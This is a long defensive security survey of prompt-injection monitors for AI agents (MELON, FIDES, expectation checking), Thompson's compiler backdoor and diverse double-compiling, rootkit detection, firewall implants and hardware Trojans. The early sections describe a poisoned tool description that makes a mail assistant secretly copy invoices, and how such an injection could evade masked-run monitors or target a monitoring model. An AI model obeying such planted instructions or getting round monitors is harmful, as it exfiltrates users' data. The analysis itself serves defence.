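Without any attack, MELON reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0%, and its second run roughly doubled the cost of using the model. Repeating the user's request in the agent's input brought completion back up to 76.3%, with an average attack success rate of 0.32%. Under the strongest attack, plain MELON completed only 32.9% of user tasks, compared with 54.1% for the unprotected agent. MELON ends the session when it detects an injection, so an attacker can stop the work even without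 stealing anything.

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks and are not errors. The warning is fair, but the user did want the work done. MELON stopped about 98% of the hijackings in the strongest attack. At these rates, if 2% of a company's sessions were hijacked, about 18% of its alarms would be real. The share would be higher in a company whose users rarely ask agents to follow outside instructions.

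### What a masked run does with the invoices

MELON uses the user's request as its trusted reference. It also assumes that attackers can change only the data that tools retrieve, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it with a poisoned tool description. Such a description would appear in both runs because the model needs its list of tools each time.

If the description calls for copying on every task, MELON should flag the copying. The masked run omits the user's request for a summary, but the model still reads the instruction to copy invoices and proposes a message to the outside address. The original run proposes a message to the same address, and the two match. MELON doesn't use records of earlier sessions, so it doesn't matter that the assistant has done this since installation.

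MELON will probably miss the attack if the description calls for copying only when the user asks for something involving an invoice. Masking removes the request that meets this condition, so the masked run proposes no copy for MELON to match. The copying depends on the user's request, as a legitimate action would. MELON might still detect the attack if the condition is carelessly worded. For example, if the instruction applies whenever an invoice appears in the mail, the invoice is still among the tool results in the masked run, and the model may copy it there too.

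The request could also be poisoned, for instance if employees paste requests from a template that an attacker has altered. Masking the request would then also remove the attacker's instruction, so the resulting action would again look as if the user had wanted it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for a version with many different masking prompts, which averages the similarity scores from all the masked runs. If n is the number of runs, μ the expected score for a harmless action and θ the alarm threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most

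exp(−2n(θ − μ)²),

and a similar bound covers missed attacks. With n = 100, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But this kind of bound requires the runs to err independently. All hundred masked runs lack the user's request, so if the copying depends on that request, they will all miss it together.

An auditor could instead keep the request and replace the suspected text. An engineer writes a plain description of the search tool from its inputs and purpose, repeats the invoice task with that description, and checks whether the agent still sends the message to the outside address. This resembles Freund's comparison of a login server with the backdoor on and off. It should expose both kinds of copying, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this variant. A model's behaviour can also differ between runs by chance, so a single run without the message would not be enough to implicate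 the original description. The auditor also has to know which texts the agent reads.

### Comparing events with written expectations

Brömme proposes that a company write down what should happen during a task and compare this with records of what did happen. Each expectation is a rule about an observable event. It specifies who should act on what, what triggers the obligation, what must come first, the deadline, how many times the event should occur, and which sources must confirm it. Separate authorisations specify which tools, people and data an agent may deal with, for whom, and during what period.

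The evidence should come from outside the agent where possible, for example from the gateway that relays its mail. Each expectation that has fallen due is then in one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A record matches, and the required sources were working | The approval system recorded the user's approval |
| Unobserved | The sources were working, but no record matches | The log contains no approval |
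| Violated | Reliable records show the opposite of what the rule requires | The message went out before the approval |
| Unknown | A source was down, or the records are unclear | The approval system was offline |

Brömme argues that failing to observe an approval doesn't prove that nobody gave one, because the user could have approved the message by telephone. He also proposes a running score, the number of expected events observed so far divided by the number due so far. Suppose the rules for sending an invoice require an approval, a message to the accountant and a receipt from the accountant's mail server. If the gateway records all three, the score is 3/3. It is still 3/3 if the assistant also sends a copy to the outside address, because the score counts only required events and so can't reveal a harmful extra one.

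Checking the assistant's messages against its authorisation would reveal the extra message. If the assistant may send invoices only to addresses on a list from the accounts department, a message to any other address violates that rule, whether the assistant sends it on every task or only on invoice tasks. A rule allowing only one message per request would also catch it. An auditor can apply either rule without knowing what caused the message or how long the copying has been going on.

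This check depends on trusting the policy and the logging layer. If the company's supplier delivers a ready-made policy with the mail tool, the policy's list of allowed addresses may already contain the outside address. Brömme recommends keeping a protected history of every change to the rules, but points out that this history can accurately record a malicious policy. An administrator could also add the address unknowingly by compiling the list from the recipients of the past month's mail, which would give the written rule the same fault as a contaminated baseline.

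A poisoned logging layer is harder to notice. If the mail tool writes the records, its supplier can leave the copies out. The supplier could also put the copying in the tool's code rather than its description. The assistant would then make one ordinary call, and neither FIDES nor MELON would have a suspicious call to examine. A mail gateway that the supplier doesn't control would still record two messages. If the tool reports only one, Brömme's design records an evidence conflict, which doesn't by itself show which source is right.

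A monitor that uses a language model to interpret the records can be the target of an injection. An invoice could contain text meant for the monitor, and an assistant could forward it without breaking any rule. Brömme therefore wants any such model to run in isolation, with no power to change the rules, the stored evidence or earlier findings. He presents no tests of the design, so he reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or measured overhead.

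### Use in products in 2026

Some products now offer label tracking as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers have to switch it on, and it works only in Python. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support that is off by default and includes policies for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. That server can now attach labels to its results, and Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for other servers.

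A Sophos practitioner wrote in SC Media that none of the mainstream programs for running agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the separation of a main model from a tool-free one. Sophos sells security products, and the article argues for controls outside the model, but Microsoft's description of its own features as experimental also supports the view that adoption was limited.

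At launch, Agent Framework treated the output of a tool as trusted if the developer forgot to label it. According to Microsoft's current documentation, it now treats such output as untrusted. The stricter default doesn't help with the invoices, because it applies to what the search tool returns, and the hostile instruction is in the tool's description. The documentation also lists the system prompt as trusted data.

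Permission rules are easier to adopt because they don't require a new kind of agent. One example is the default refusal of unlisted tool calls in the AWS and SANS guidance. Help Net Security reports that the guidance names Cedar and Open Policy Agent, two existing systems for writing and enforcing such rules, and calls for high-impact actions to go to a person however confident the agent is. The mail assistant needs permission to send mail, so its rules have to restrict recipients as well as tools.

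### An inventory of everything the agent reads

FIDES relies on someone having correctly decided which texts to trust, so an audit of an agent that is already running can start by listing those texts. The most reliable way to list them is to capture, from outside the agent, the complete input that its program sends to the model. Configuration files are less reliable because they may give an MCP server's address but not its tool descriptions. The auditor should capture the input for several kinds of task, so that the list includes skills that only some tasks load.

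For each text, the auditor records where it came from, who wrote it, when it last changed and who approved it. The inventory for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Text | Origin | Author | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Company's code repository | Named employee | Keep |
| Description of the search tool | Supplier's server, fetched in every session | Unknown person at the supplier | Replace with a description written in-house |
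| Skill for expense reports | Public registry | Anonymous account | Remove |
| Memory entry about a supplier's new bank details | Earlier session | Assistant, after reading an outside email | Delete |
| Memory entry about the user's working hours | Earlier session | Assistant, at the user's request | Keep after the user confirms it |

The agent then loads only the texts that somebody can account for. Memory needs repeated review because the agent keeps adding to it, and the SC Media article advises logging every write to memory as a security event. Without such a log, nobody can tell where an old entry came from, and it may be simplest to delete the whole memory, even though the agent will lose some useful facts.

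A text from a known author can still be unsafe. The mail tool's supplier may be well known and may have signed its software, as SolarWinds did, but somebody still has to read the description and ask why a search tool needs instructions about sending mail. Reviewing a few dozen short descriptions this way is manageable, but long skills with scripts take much longer, and a reviewer can miss an innocently worded instruction. The restriction on recipients would block the copies even if the reviewer had missed the instruction.

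Companies will want to test the new rules before enforcing them. Microsoft's documentation suggests a trial period in which labels spread as usual but nothing is blocked until the false alarm rate is acceptable. This works for an agent known to be clean. But if the mail assistant has been copying invoices to an outside address since installation, that address will probably be among the most frequent entries in the trial's results, and an administrator in a hurry could mistake it for a false alarm and allow it. The administrator can ask the accounts department who owns each address and refuse any that nobody recognises, however often it appears.

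## The compiler backdoor and the use of a second, independent compiler

An auditor who reads a tool description sees the same words as the agent. In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers write and review source code, but the processor runs machine code, a long series of numbers that few people can read. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, and if it adds something, a reviewer can read every line of the source and find nothing wrong.

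Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an earlier version of the compiler to compile the new one. A backdoor in one version can pass to all later versions, even if it never appears in their source code.

### Thompson's construction

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains how to build a compiler backdoor. He had read of the possibility in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) identifies the critique as a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

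The construction uses a program that outputs its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and reproduce that code too.

The backdoor also relies on a compiler's ability to contain information that is missing from its source. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To teach the compiler this symbol, a programmer writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v as 11. The number is no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

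Thompson's attack on the Unix C compiler went as follows:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of the login program. When the compiler finds a match, it produces a login program that accepts a password known to the attacker as well as the user's own.
2. Add code that recognises the source of the compiler. When the compiler finds a match, it inserts both pieces of added code into its output, using the self-reproducing technique.
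3. Compile the altered source with the ordinary compiler and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source.

Anyone who later compiles the clean compiler source gets an altered compiler, and anyone who compiles the clean login source gets a login program with a backdoor.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. He also altered their disassembler, a tool that displays machine code as readable instructions, so that it hid the added code. Wheeler's dissertation reports that nobody detected the attack, but he later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproduction, but Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what they had found. Looking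 for anomalies worked here only because the bug made each build differ from the last. In 2023, Russ Cox published a version of Thompson's code without the bug.

### Two compilers from one source

Write c(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from source s. Let s be the clean source of a compiler, C the clean compiler that belongs to it, and A the altered one. If both compilers always give the same output for the same input, then

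c(s, C) = C and c(s, A) = A.

Each compiler reproduces itself exactly from the same source. An auditor who has only A will get A every time they recompile s. Fingerprints of earlier builds don't help if altered compilers produced those builds too.

Compiler developers often run a similar check, the bootstrap test. They compile a compiler with itself, use the result to compile the same source again, and check that the two results are identical. This finds many accidental errors, but Wheeler points out that a maliciously altered compiler can pass it. Monitoring what the compiler does is no better, because an altered compiler behaves normally except on a few particular inputs, which ordinary testing is very unlikely to include.

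In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier summed up the general view as "everyone knows that there's no defense", then introduced Wheeler's work as an exception.

### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested the defence in a short posting in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tested it. For a compiler A that supposedly compiled itself from source s, the procedure is:

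1. Compile s with A and check that the result is A. If it isn't, the auditor probably has the wrong source, settings or libraries.
2. Compile s with a second compiler, T, which has a different origin. Call the result B₁.
3. Compile s with B₁. Call the result B₂.
4. Compare B₂ with A bit for bit.

B₁ will almost certainly differ from A even without tampering, because two compilers rarely translate a large program into the same machine code. But B₁ and an honest A are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it differently, but both translations print 4. A compiler's output is another program, so B₁ and an honest A should produce identical programs from the same source, which is why the procedure needs a second compilation.

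If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not reproduce it, B₁ is a faithful translation of the clean source. B₂ is then the clean compiler C, which differs from A. The auditor does not need a copy of C from before the attack, because the procedure produces C.

The second compiler does not have to be clean. It can be slow, have bugs, or even contain backdoors, provided that none of them affects this particular result. The possible outcomes are:

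| Suspect compiler A | Second compiler T | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing in T affects the result | Match |
| Altered | Nothing in T affects the result | Mismatch |
| Clean | T's own backdoor changes the result | Mismatch, a false alarm about A |
| Altered | T causes exactly the same alteration | Match, and the auditor misses the backdoor |

The procedure also requires that T can compile s, including any non-standard language features that s uses. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic (it must always give the same output for the same input), but T need not be. The operating system, the comparison program and the auditor's copies of s and A must be free of tampering that would affect the result.

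Given these assumptions, Wheeler proved formally that a match means A corresponds to s. He also proved that an honestly built compiler always matches under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, though not necessarily that there has been an attack.

A company could instead use T for everything, but it would then depend on T as completely as it had depended on A. When T serves only as a check, an attacker must have altered both compilers in the same way to escape detection. The auditor can also choose T after the attack, or write a simple compiler and keep it secret.

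### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first demonstrated the method in a 2005 conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, on the small C compiler tcc, with GCC as the second compiler. The outputs did not match at first, and after much effort he traced the differences to two faults in tcc. One made tcc produce longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. The other left two unused bytes unset whenever tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes. Once he had worked around both faults, the outputs were identical.

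The dissertation reports the test on a deliberately corrupted compiler. The researcher Goerigk had written two small compilers for Lisp, one correct and one with a backdoor of Thompson's kind. Both translated a factorial function identically, and each could reproduce itself from the clean source. But when compiling a one-line login program that returns "This is the correct login", the corrupted compiler changed "correct" to "incorrect".

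Wheeler ran the procedure with an existing Lisp system, GNU Clisp, as the second compiler. The result was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The correct compiler had about 60 lines. The corrupted one had 269 more, including the text of the login program, which would show an auditor where to look.

Wheeler knew that this laboratory example was corrupted, so the result confirms that the method works as the proof predicts but does not show how often it would detect real attacks. Such attacks may be rare. Wheeler repeats one programmer's story of a former graduate student who altered a university's compiler so that it reinfected itself and added a backdoor to the login program, but the story comes from a question-and-answer website.

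The third demonstration showed that the method works on a large compiler. Wheeler applied it to version 3.0.4 of GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second, and every component he compared was identical. He had hoped to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers had not recorded enough information for anyone to rebuild it exactly, so he tested a copy he had built himself. He left out the assembler, which turns GCC's output into machine code, although an attacker could put a backdoor there too.

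### What a match proves

Under the assumptions, a match proves that the compiler does what its source specifies, but not that the source is harmless. If the compiler's developers wrote the backdoor into the source, B₂ and A will both contain it and still match.

Wheeler gives an example that falls short of an attack. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect such a feature, because the supplier intended it.

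The source of older versions also matters. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to the source of version 4 of a compiler, compiles version 5 with version 4, and removes the backdoor from the source of version 5. To check version 5, an auditor has to use the source of version 4 in the first compilation, so the backdoor gets into B₁ and from there into B₂. The outputs match, and only someone who also reads the source of version 4 will find the backdoor.

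Even so, a match makes an audit much more practical, because reviewers can read source code instead of machine code. They still have to read the exact source that was compiled, which was the difficulty with the release archives of XZ Utils. A skilled attacker can also write malicious source that looks innocent.

### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling checks compilers, but users also need to know whether other programs correspond to their source. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets an identical program. Several people can then compile a program separately and compare the results. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, says the aim is for them to agree on whether a build was compromised. Such a comparison could have exposed the backdoor in Orion.

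In May 2026, the release team of Debian, a large Linux distribution, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The rule applies from Debian 14, which is due in 2027. Debian's software now keeps new packages that fail the reproducibility check out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. In a follow-up message, Paul Gevers of the release team said there would be exceptions, which he hoped would become fewer over time.

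The results come from a server that tries to rebuild the packages Debian actually distributes, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles come from a language model, gives second-hand figures from the time of the announcement. Of the packages that work on any type of processor, 23,731 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of 98.3%. But these packages mostly contain scripts, documentation and data, so the rate is weak evidence about the machine code that a C compiler produces.

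Reproducible Builds (July 2025) reported that reproducible builds had also become an official goal for SUSE's enterprise version of Linux, and that Google had started its own rebuilding project.

App stores can make it hard for users to check an app by rebuilding it, because users need the distributed program in a form they can compare with the rebuild. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, unknowingly added malicious code to their apps. FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected. Rebuilding one of them with the genuine Xcode should have produced a different program. But Apple encrypts the apps in its store, and the messaging company Telegram says that outsiders can't extract the program without removing the phone's restrictions. On Android, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had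 broken reproducible builds for Signal, another messaging app.

Reproducible builds also don't detect Thompson's attack, because everyone who rebuilds a package uses the specified compiler. If that compiler has a backdoor, a hundred independent volunteers will all get the same altered login program, and their agreement will seem to confirm that it is genuine. The practice protects against tampering at one builder's site, but the compiler needs a separate check. Diverse double-compiling provides one, and it depends on reproducible builds because it requires a compiler that somebody can rebuild exactly.

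### Starting from a small seed

Developers can also avoid a suspect compiler by building a new one from a seed, a program small enough for a person to inspect in its compiled form. They use the seed to build a simple compiler from source, use that compiler to build a more capable one, and continue until they can compile a whole operating system.

GNU Mes, a small C compiler combined with an interpreter for the language Scheme, is one step in such a chain. The operating system GNU Guix uses it. According to the project's description, which Wheeler quotes, Mes helped halve the size of the uninspectable programs that Guix starts from. The stated aim of Mes is to help build everything from source.

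The small seed reduces how much machine code people have to trust, but they still have to inspect the seed and read the source used at each later stage. Mes is itself compiled at some point in the chain, so its developers applied diverse double-compiling to it. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of the method on a compiler by anyone other than himself. The developers compiled Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and all the results were identical.

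*A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, published by Laurent Huberdeau in January 2026, describes such a chain that starts from a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Several independently written shells follow the POSIX standard, so an auditor could in principle start the chain from more than one of them and compare the results.

### How independent the second compiler is

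The strength of the comparison depends on how independent the two compilers are. In the Mes test, three of the checks used versions of GCC, so a backdoor that had passed from one version to the next could have affected all three checks. The systems also shared much of their other software, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. Wheeler concludes that the test increased confidence only to a limited extent.

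Wheeler's own test of tcc has the same weakness. GCC had compiled the first version of tcc in the chain and was also the second compiler. If GCC had contained a backdoor designed for tcc, both sides of the comparison could have inherited it and matched. He recommends a second compiler that shares no code with the suspect and that no version of the suspect has ever compiled.

Using several second compilers helps much less if they share a component that may be compromised. Suppose an auditor uses three, each with a 5% chance of containing an alteration that would hide the backdoor. If these chances are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1% chance that something they all share, such as a common ancestor, contains the alteration, the probability of missing the backdoor rises to about 1 in 100, and adding more compilers with the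 same ancestor will barely reduce it.

In an experiment where different programmers wrote programs to the same specification, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler replies that this result concerns accidental errors over a wide range of inputs, whereas two compilers are extremely unlikely to make the same self-reproducing change to one particular source by accident. This is convincing for accidents, but an attacker could deliberately put the same change into both compilers.

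Wheeler answers that the attacker doesn't know which compiler the auditor will choose, but in practice there may be few candidates. Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried, which is partly why he settled on version 3.0.4. An attacker hiding a backdoor in a large compiler could focus on the few others able to compile its source.

A compiler much older than the suspect one is unlikely to contain code that recognises it, if the auditor can show that the old copy is original. Wheeler suggests comparing several copies kept by different people to check this. An auditor can also rename variables and reorder parts of the source before the first compilation, so that a backdoor triggered by a particular pattern no longer activates.

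Independent compilers may still run on the same hardware. Wheeler ran both of his C compiler tests on x86 computers. Intel makes both x86 processors and the second compiler used in the GCC test, so the two compilers could have depended on the same supplier. Repeating the procedure on another type of processor, or on a simulated one, makes a shared alteration less likely.

The operating system could also undermine the comparison by giving the comparison program a clean copy of the compiler while running an altered one. To rule this out, Wheeler recommends shutting the machine down and copying the compiler directly from its disk.

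## Rootkits and altered chips: examining a machine from outside

Wheeler advises shutting a machine down before copying its compiler, because the operating system may misreport its files. Attackers cause this with a rootkit, a program that intercepts requests for lists of files or running programs and removes its own entries from the results. A virus scanner on the same machine then misses the hidden files.

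An auditor can get around this by obtaining the same information in a way the attacker does not control, such as by reading the raw contents of the disk, examining a copy of the memory, or imaging a chip with a microscope.

### Two lists of the same disk

Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, describe a Microsoft Research tool that finds rootkits by the fact that they hide. To look for hidden files, GhostBuster works as follows:

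1. It asks Windows for a list of all files in the ordinary way. A rootkit that filters such requests removes its own files from this list.
2. It reads the disk's index of files, the Master File Table, directly. This bypasses the functions that the rootkit has altered, so the hidden files appear.
3. It compares the two lists and reports every file that is only on the second.

Both lists describe the machine at nearly the same moment, so GhostBuster needs no earlier snapshot. Wang and colleagues call this a cross-view comparison, as opposed to Tripwire's cross-time comparison with a stored baseline. A rootkit that was present when the owner first switched the machine on produces the same discrepancy as one that arrived yesterday. Cross-view comparison also raises fewer false alarms, because legitimate programs constantly change files but rarely hide them.

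The files in the second list but not the first are the attacker's files that the rootkit hides. *Strider GhostBuster*, an earlier report on GhostBuster, states that "the best way to hide is not trying to hide." If the rootkit hides none of the attacker's files, the tool reports nothing, however many there are.

However, an attacker who stops hiding becomes visible to other tools. Wang and colleagues infected a machine with Hacker Defender, then a popular rootkit, and ran a commercial virus scanner on it. The scanner had the right signatures but found nothing, because the rootkit hid its files from it. They then ran GhostBuster's code inside the scanner's own process, which exposed the hidden files. If the rootkit hid its files from the scanner, GhostBuster would now detect the hiding, and if it left them visible, the scanner would match their signatures. An implant that doesn't hide and has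 no known signature would escape both.

### What GhostBuster found

The researchers tested GhostBuster on 12 programs that hide things, including rootkits, a keystroke logger and commercial programs for hiding private files. They also measured how long the scans took on eight ordinary machines and how many false alarms they raised.

| What the programs hid | Where GhostBuster looked for it | Programs detected | Scan time | False alarms |
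|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Master File Table | 10 of 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes, but 38 minutes on one machine | 0 |
| Settings that start a program automatically | Raw settings files | 6 of 6 | 18 to 63 seconds | 1 |
| Running programs or their components | Lists in the kernel, the core of the operating system | 5 of 5 | 1 to 5 seconds | 0 |

(Some programs hid more than one kind of thing.)

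The single false alarm came from a corrupted setting. These are good results, but the researchers chose programs they knew would hide themselves, so the table cannot be used to estimate what share of all malicious software GhostBuster would find.

One of the programs, a rootkit called FU, shows how the method can fail. Other rootkits altered the list of running programs that Windows reports, whereas FU deleted entries from the kernel list used to produce that report. GhostBuster's usual second view came from the same kernel list, so the two views agreed. The tool found the hidden program only in an advanced mode, which reads another kernel list kept for a different purpose. The comparison, like that of the two compilers in Wheeler's procedure, is useful only if the attacker has not altered both sides in the same way.

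A rootkit with enough privileges can interfere with any scan that runs on the infected system. Wang and colleagues therefore also made the second list after starting the machine from a clean CD, so that the rootkit was not running. Restarting added as much as three minutes, and files that changed between the two scans caused some false alarms. Seven of the machines had at most two false alarms each. The eighth had seven, which fell to two when the researchers disabled a management service. On a virtual machine, they could scan the same disk image from inside and outside, and they got no false alarms.

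The CD becomes the trusted reference, so it has to come from somewhere other than the suspect machine. Starting from a CD doesn't help with malicious code in the BIOS (the built-in program that starts a computer), in a video card's memory, or inside a legitimate process, all of which Wang and colleagues explicitly left out of scope. In *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (June 2005), Rutkowska remarked that many people had begun to see such tools as the ultimate way to detect all rootkits and compromises, and announced an article in response.

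### Hashes reported by a separate chip

Measured boot uses a hardware component, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), to record what a computer loads as it starts. A TPM is a small security chip or an equivalent part of the processor. It stores hashes, the kind of fingerprint that Tripwire computes for files.

When the computer starts, a small piece of fixed code hashes the next program, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then runs the program. That program does the same for the one after it. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's register. It can only ask the TPM to update the register by the rule

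new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

The final value therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A malicious startup program can misreport the programs it loads, but its own hash enters the register before it runs, and it can't undo that update.

Remote attestation lets another computer check the result. The other computer sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an answer from before the compromise. The other computer then compares the signed value with the one it expects.

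A match shows that the machine loaded the expected versions of the measured programs, not that those versions are free of malicious code. If a company had attested the Orion program on its servers in 2020 using expected hashes from SolarWinds, every server with the backdoored update would have passed. A company that instead records the expected values from its own machines on their first day has only a more tamper-resistant version of Tripwire's baseline.

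The hashes also describe programs only as they were when loaded. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can change it in memory without affecting the register. Settings are harder to check than programs because they legitimately differ between machines. Wang and colleagues note that most Windows rootkits of their time left the operating system's files alone and added themselves to the settings that start programs automatically, as much legitimate software does. A known-good hash of the operating system would not have exposed them. It could expose malicious changes to the operating system even if the attacker did not hide them, so the researchers regard the two approaches as complementary.

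Secure Boot, a related safeguard, checks each startup program's signature and refuses to run one that fails. It protects a machine that nobody is monitoring, but it relies on the signer just as measured boot relies on the source of the expected hashes.

### Cisco firewalls that gave false answers

In *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to examine their Cisco ASA firewalls, which might already be compromised. These firewalls control the traffic between a network and the internet and let staff log in from outside. Attackers had used previously unknown flaws to take over the firewalls and had altered their read-only memory so that the compromise survived restarts and software updates. Cisco believed the attackers had been able to do this since at least 2024, so an agency's records of a firewall's normal behaviour might well have included the attackers'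 activity.

By the end of the next day, agencies had to take a core dump (a copy of the device's memory) from each internet-facing ASA hardware device and upload it to CISA for analysis. If CISA found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the firewall without switching it off. Otherwise the agency had to install Cisco's updates and permanently disconnect models whose support was about to end.

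The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) analysed the malicious software in *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), and its findings explain why the analysis had to happen elsewhere. LINE VIPER, the implant that the attackers used for spying, altered the firewall's own inspection commands:

| What an administrator tried | What the infected firewall did |
|---|---|
| Compute a hash of the main program in memory | Returned the hash of the legitimate program |
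| Copy that memory to another machine | Restarted |
| Take a core dump | Restarted without producing one |
| Read the log | Omitted certain messages, including those that record connections |

CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* based tests on several of these tricks. It told agencies to have the firewall compute the hash, copy the memory off the device, and compute the hash again on another machine, which is a cross-view comparison like GhostBuster's. A crash during these steps or missing connection messages could be a sign of compromise, and the point at which the messages disappeared from old logs could show when the tampering began. Administrators had to follow the instructions exactly and could not even use the tab key to complete a command, because the attackers had rigged tab completion to crash the device.

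The suspect device produces its own core dump, so the dump is not a fully independent view. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem in 2005, when they deliberately crashed Windows to copy its memory. They warned that future malware might intercept the crash and remove its traces from the copy. LINE VIPER used a cruder method, restarting the device before it could produce a core dump, and that restart is at least noticeable.

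The restart also removed LINE VIPER, which existed only in memory, so a second attempt at a core dump could succeed. RayInitiator, the implant in the startup code, remained and let the attackers load LINE VIPER again. It altered an entry in a table that the firewall uses to process login requests. That entry is normally empty, and the NCSC published a short program that looks for the entry in a core dump and raises an alarm if it contains anything. This check relies on knowledge of how Cisco's software works, so it doesn't matter how long the implant has been there. The NCSC had not tried the program on every version of the software and did not guarantee that it would catch every case.

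The NCSC had seen RayInitiator only on models that lacked Secure Boot. CISA said that Secure Boot on Firepower, a newer line of Cisco firewalls, would detect the changes to read-only memory. For Firepower devices running Cisco's Threat Defense software, the directive required agencies to install updates and report an inventory, but not to submit a core dump.

### An implant that outlasted the updates

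In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the NCSC announced that a different implant, FIRESTARTER, could survive updates and restarts on Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, CISA found it on a federal agency's Firepower device after network monitoring revealed suspicious connections. The attackers had installed it before the agency applied the September updates. In March, nearly six months after the initial breach, they used it to put LINE VIPER back.

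When the device began to shut down or restart, FIRESTARTER copied itself to a second location and added itself to a settings file that determines which programs run at startup. Secure Boot probably missed it because, as Wang and colleagues explained in 2005, a setting can make signed startup programs run something extra while the programs themselves remain unchanged. Pulling out the power cord removed the implant because the sudden loss of power prevented it from copying itself.

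Here a network sensor succeeded where the update had failed. The sensor was outside the firewall, so the implant could not edit its records the way LINE VIPER edited the firewall's log. But the sensor could find the implant only when the attackers communicated with it, and a firewall that they left alone for six months would have given the sensor little to detect.

CISA now required core dumps from the newer devices too. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that agencies had until 24 April to complete the checks and updates, and until 30 April to cut the power and restart the devices.

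The first published test for FIRESTARTER was a search for a running process named lina_cs. Cisco (2026) cautioned that the attackers could change the name. It later added that a legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck and causes a false alarm, and explained how to tell the two apart. Cisco recommended erasing and reinstalling any suspected device rather than unplugging it, which can corrupt the disk. After a confirmed compromise, it advised owners to distrust the entire configuration and replace all passwords, certificates and keys.

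### Chips without a golden specimen

A reinstalled firewall still runs on the same chips. Most companies that design chips send a layout file, which specifies the position of every transistor and wire, to a separate manufacturer called a foundry. Someone who alters the file in transit or at the foundry can add a backdoor, called a hardware Trojan, that no software update can remove.

The traditional way to look for a Trojan is to compare a suspect chip with a golden chip, one known to match the intended design. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reviews two versions of this comparison. An engineer can image both chips layer by layer, which is slow and expensive. Measuring signals such as power consumption is cheaper but typically misses a Trojan more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design.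 On a chip with ten million logic cells, these measurements would miss a Trojan of a few hundred cells.

A golden chip is a physical clean baseline, but one may not exist. If the attacker altered the design file before production began, every chip from the foundry contains the same Trojan, so comparing the chips with each other won't reveal it.

Some methods therefore compare parts of a single chip with each other. Suppose a chip has four identical processor cores that should each draw 100 milliamps during the same calculation. Because of small manufacturing differences, the average current varies between chips with a standard deviation of 10 milliamps, but between cores on the same chip the standard deviation is only 1 milliamp. A Trojan that adds 3 milliamps to one core is invisible in a comparison between chips, where it amounts to 0.3 standard deviations. Compared with the average of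 the other three cores on the same chip, the affected core is about 2.6 standard deviations too high. This comparison can't detect the Trojan if all four cores contain it, because their currents rise by the same amount.

Auditors can also compare a chip with itself at different times. *TeSR*, cited in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), repeats the same operations and compares the current the chip draws each time. A circuit without a Trojan should draw the same current whenever it starts from the same state. A Trojan that counts events before it activates will be in a different state on each repetition, which can change the current slightly. A Trojan that only waits for a particular input keeps no such count, so this comparison is likely to miss it.

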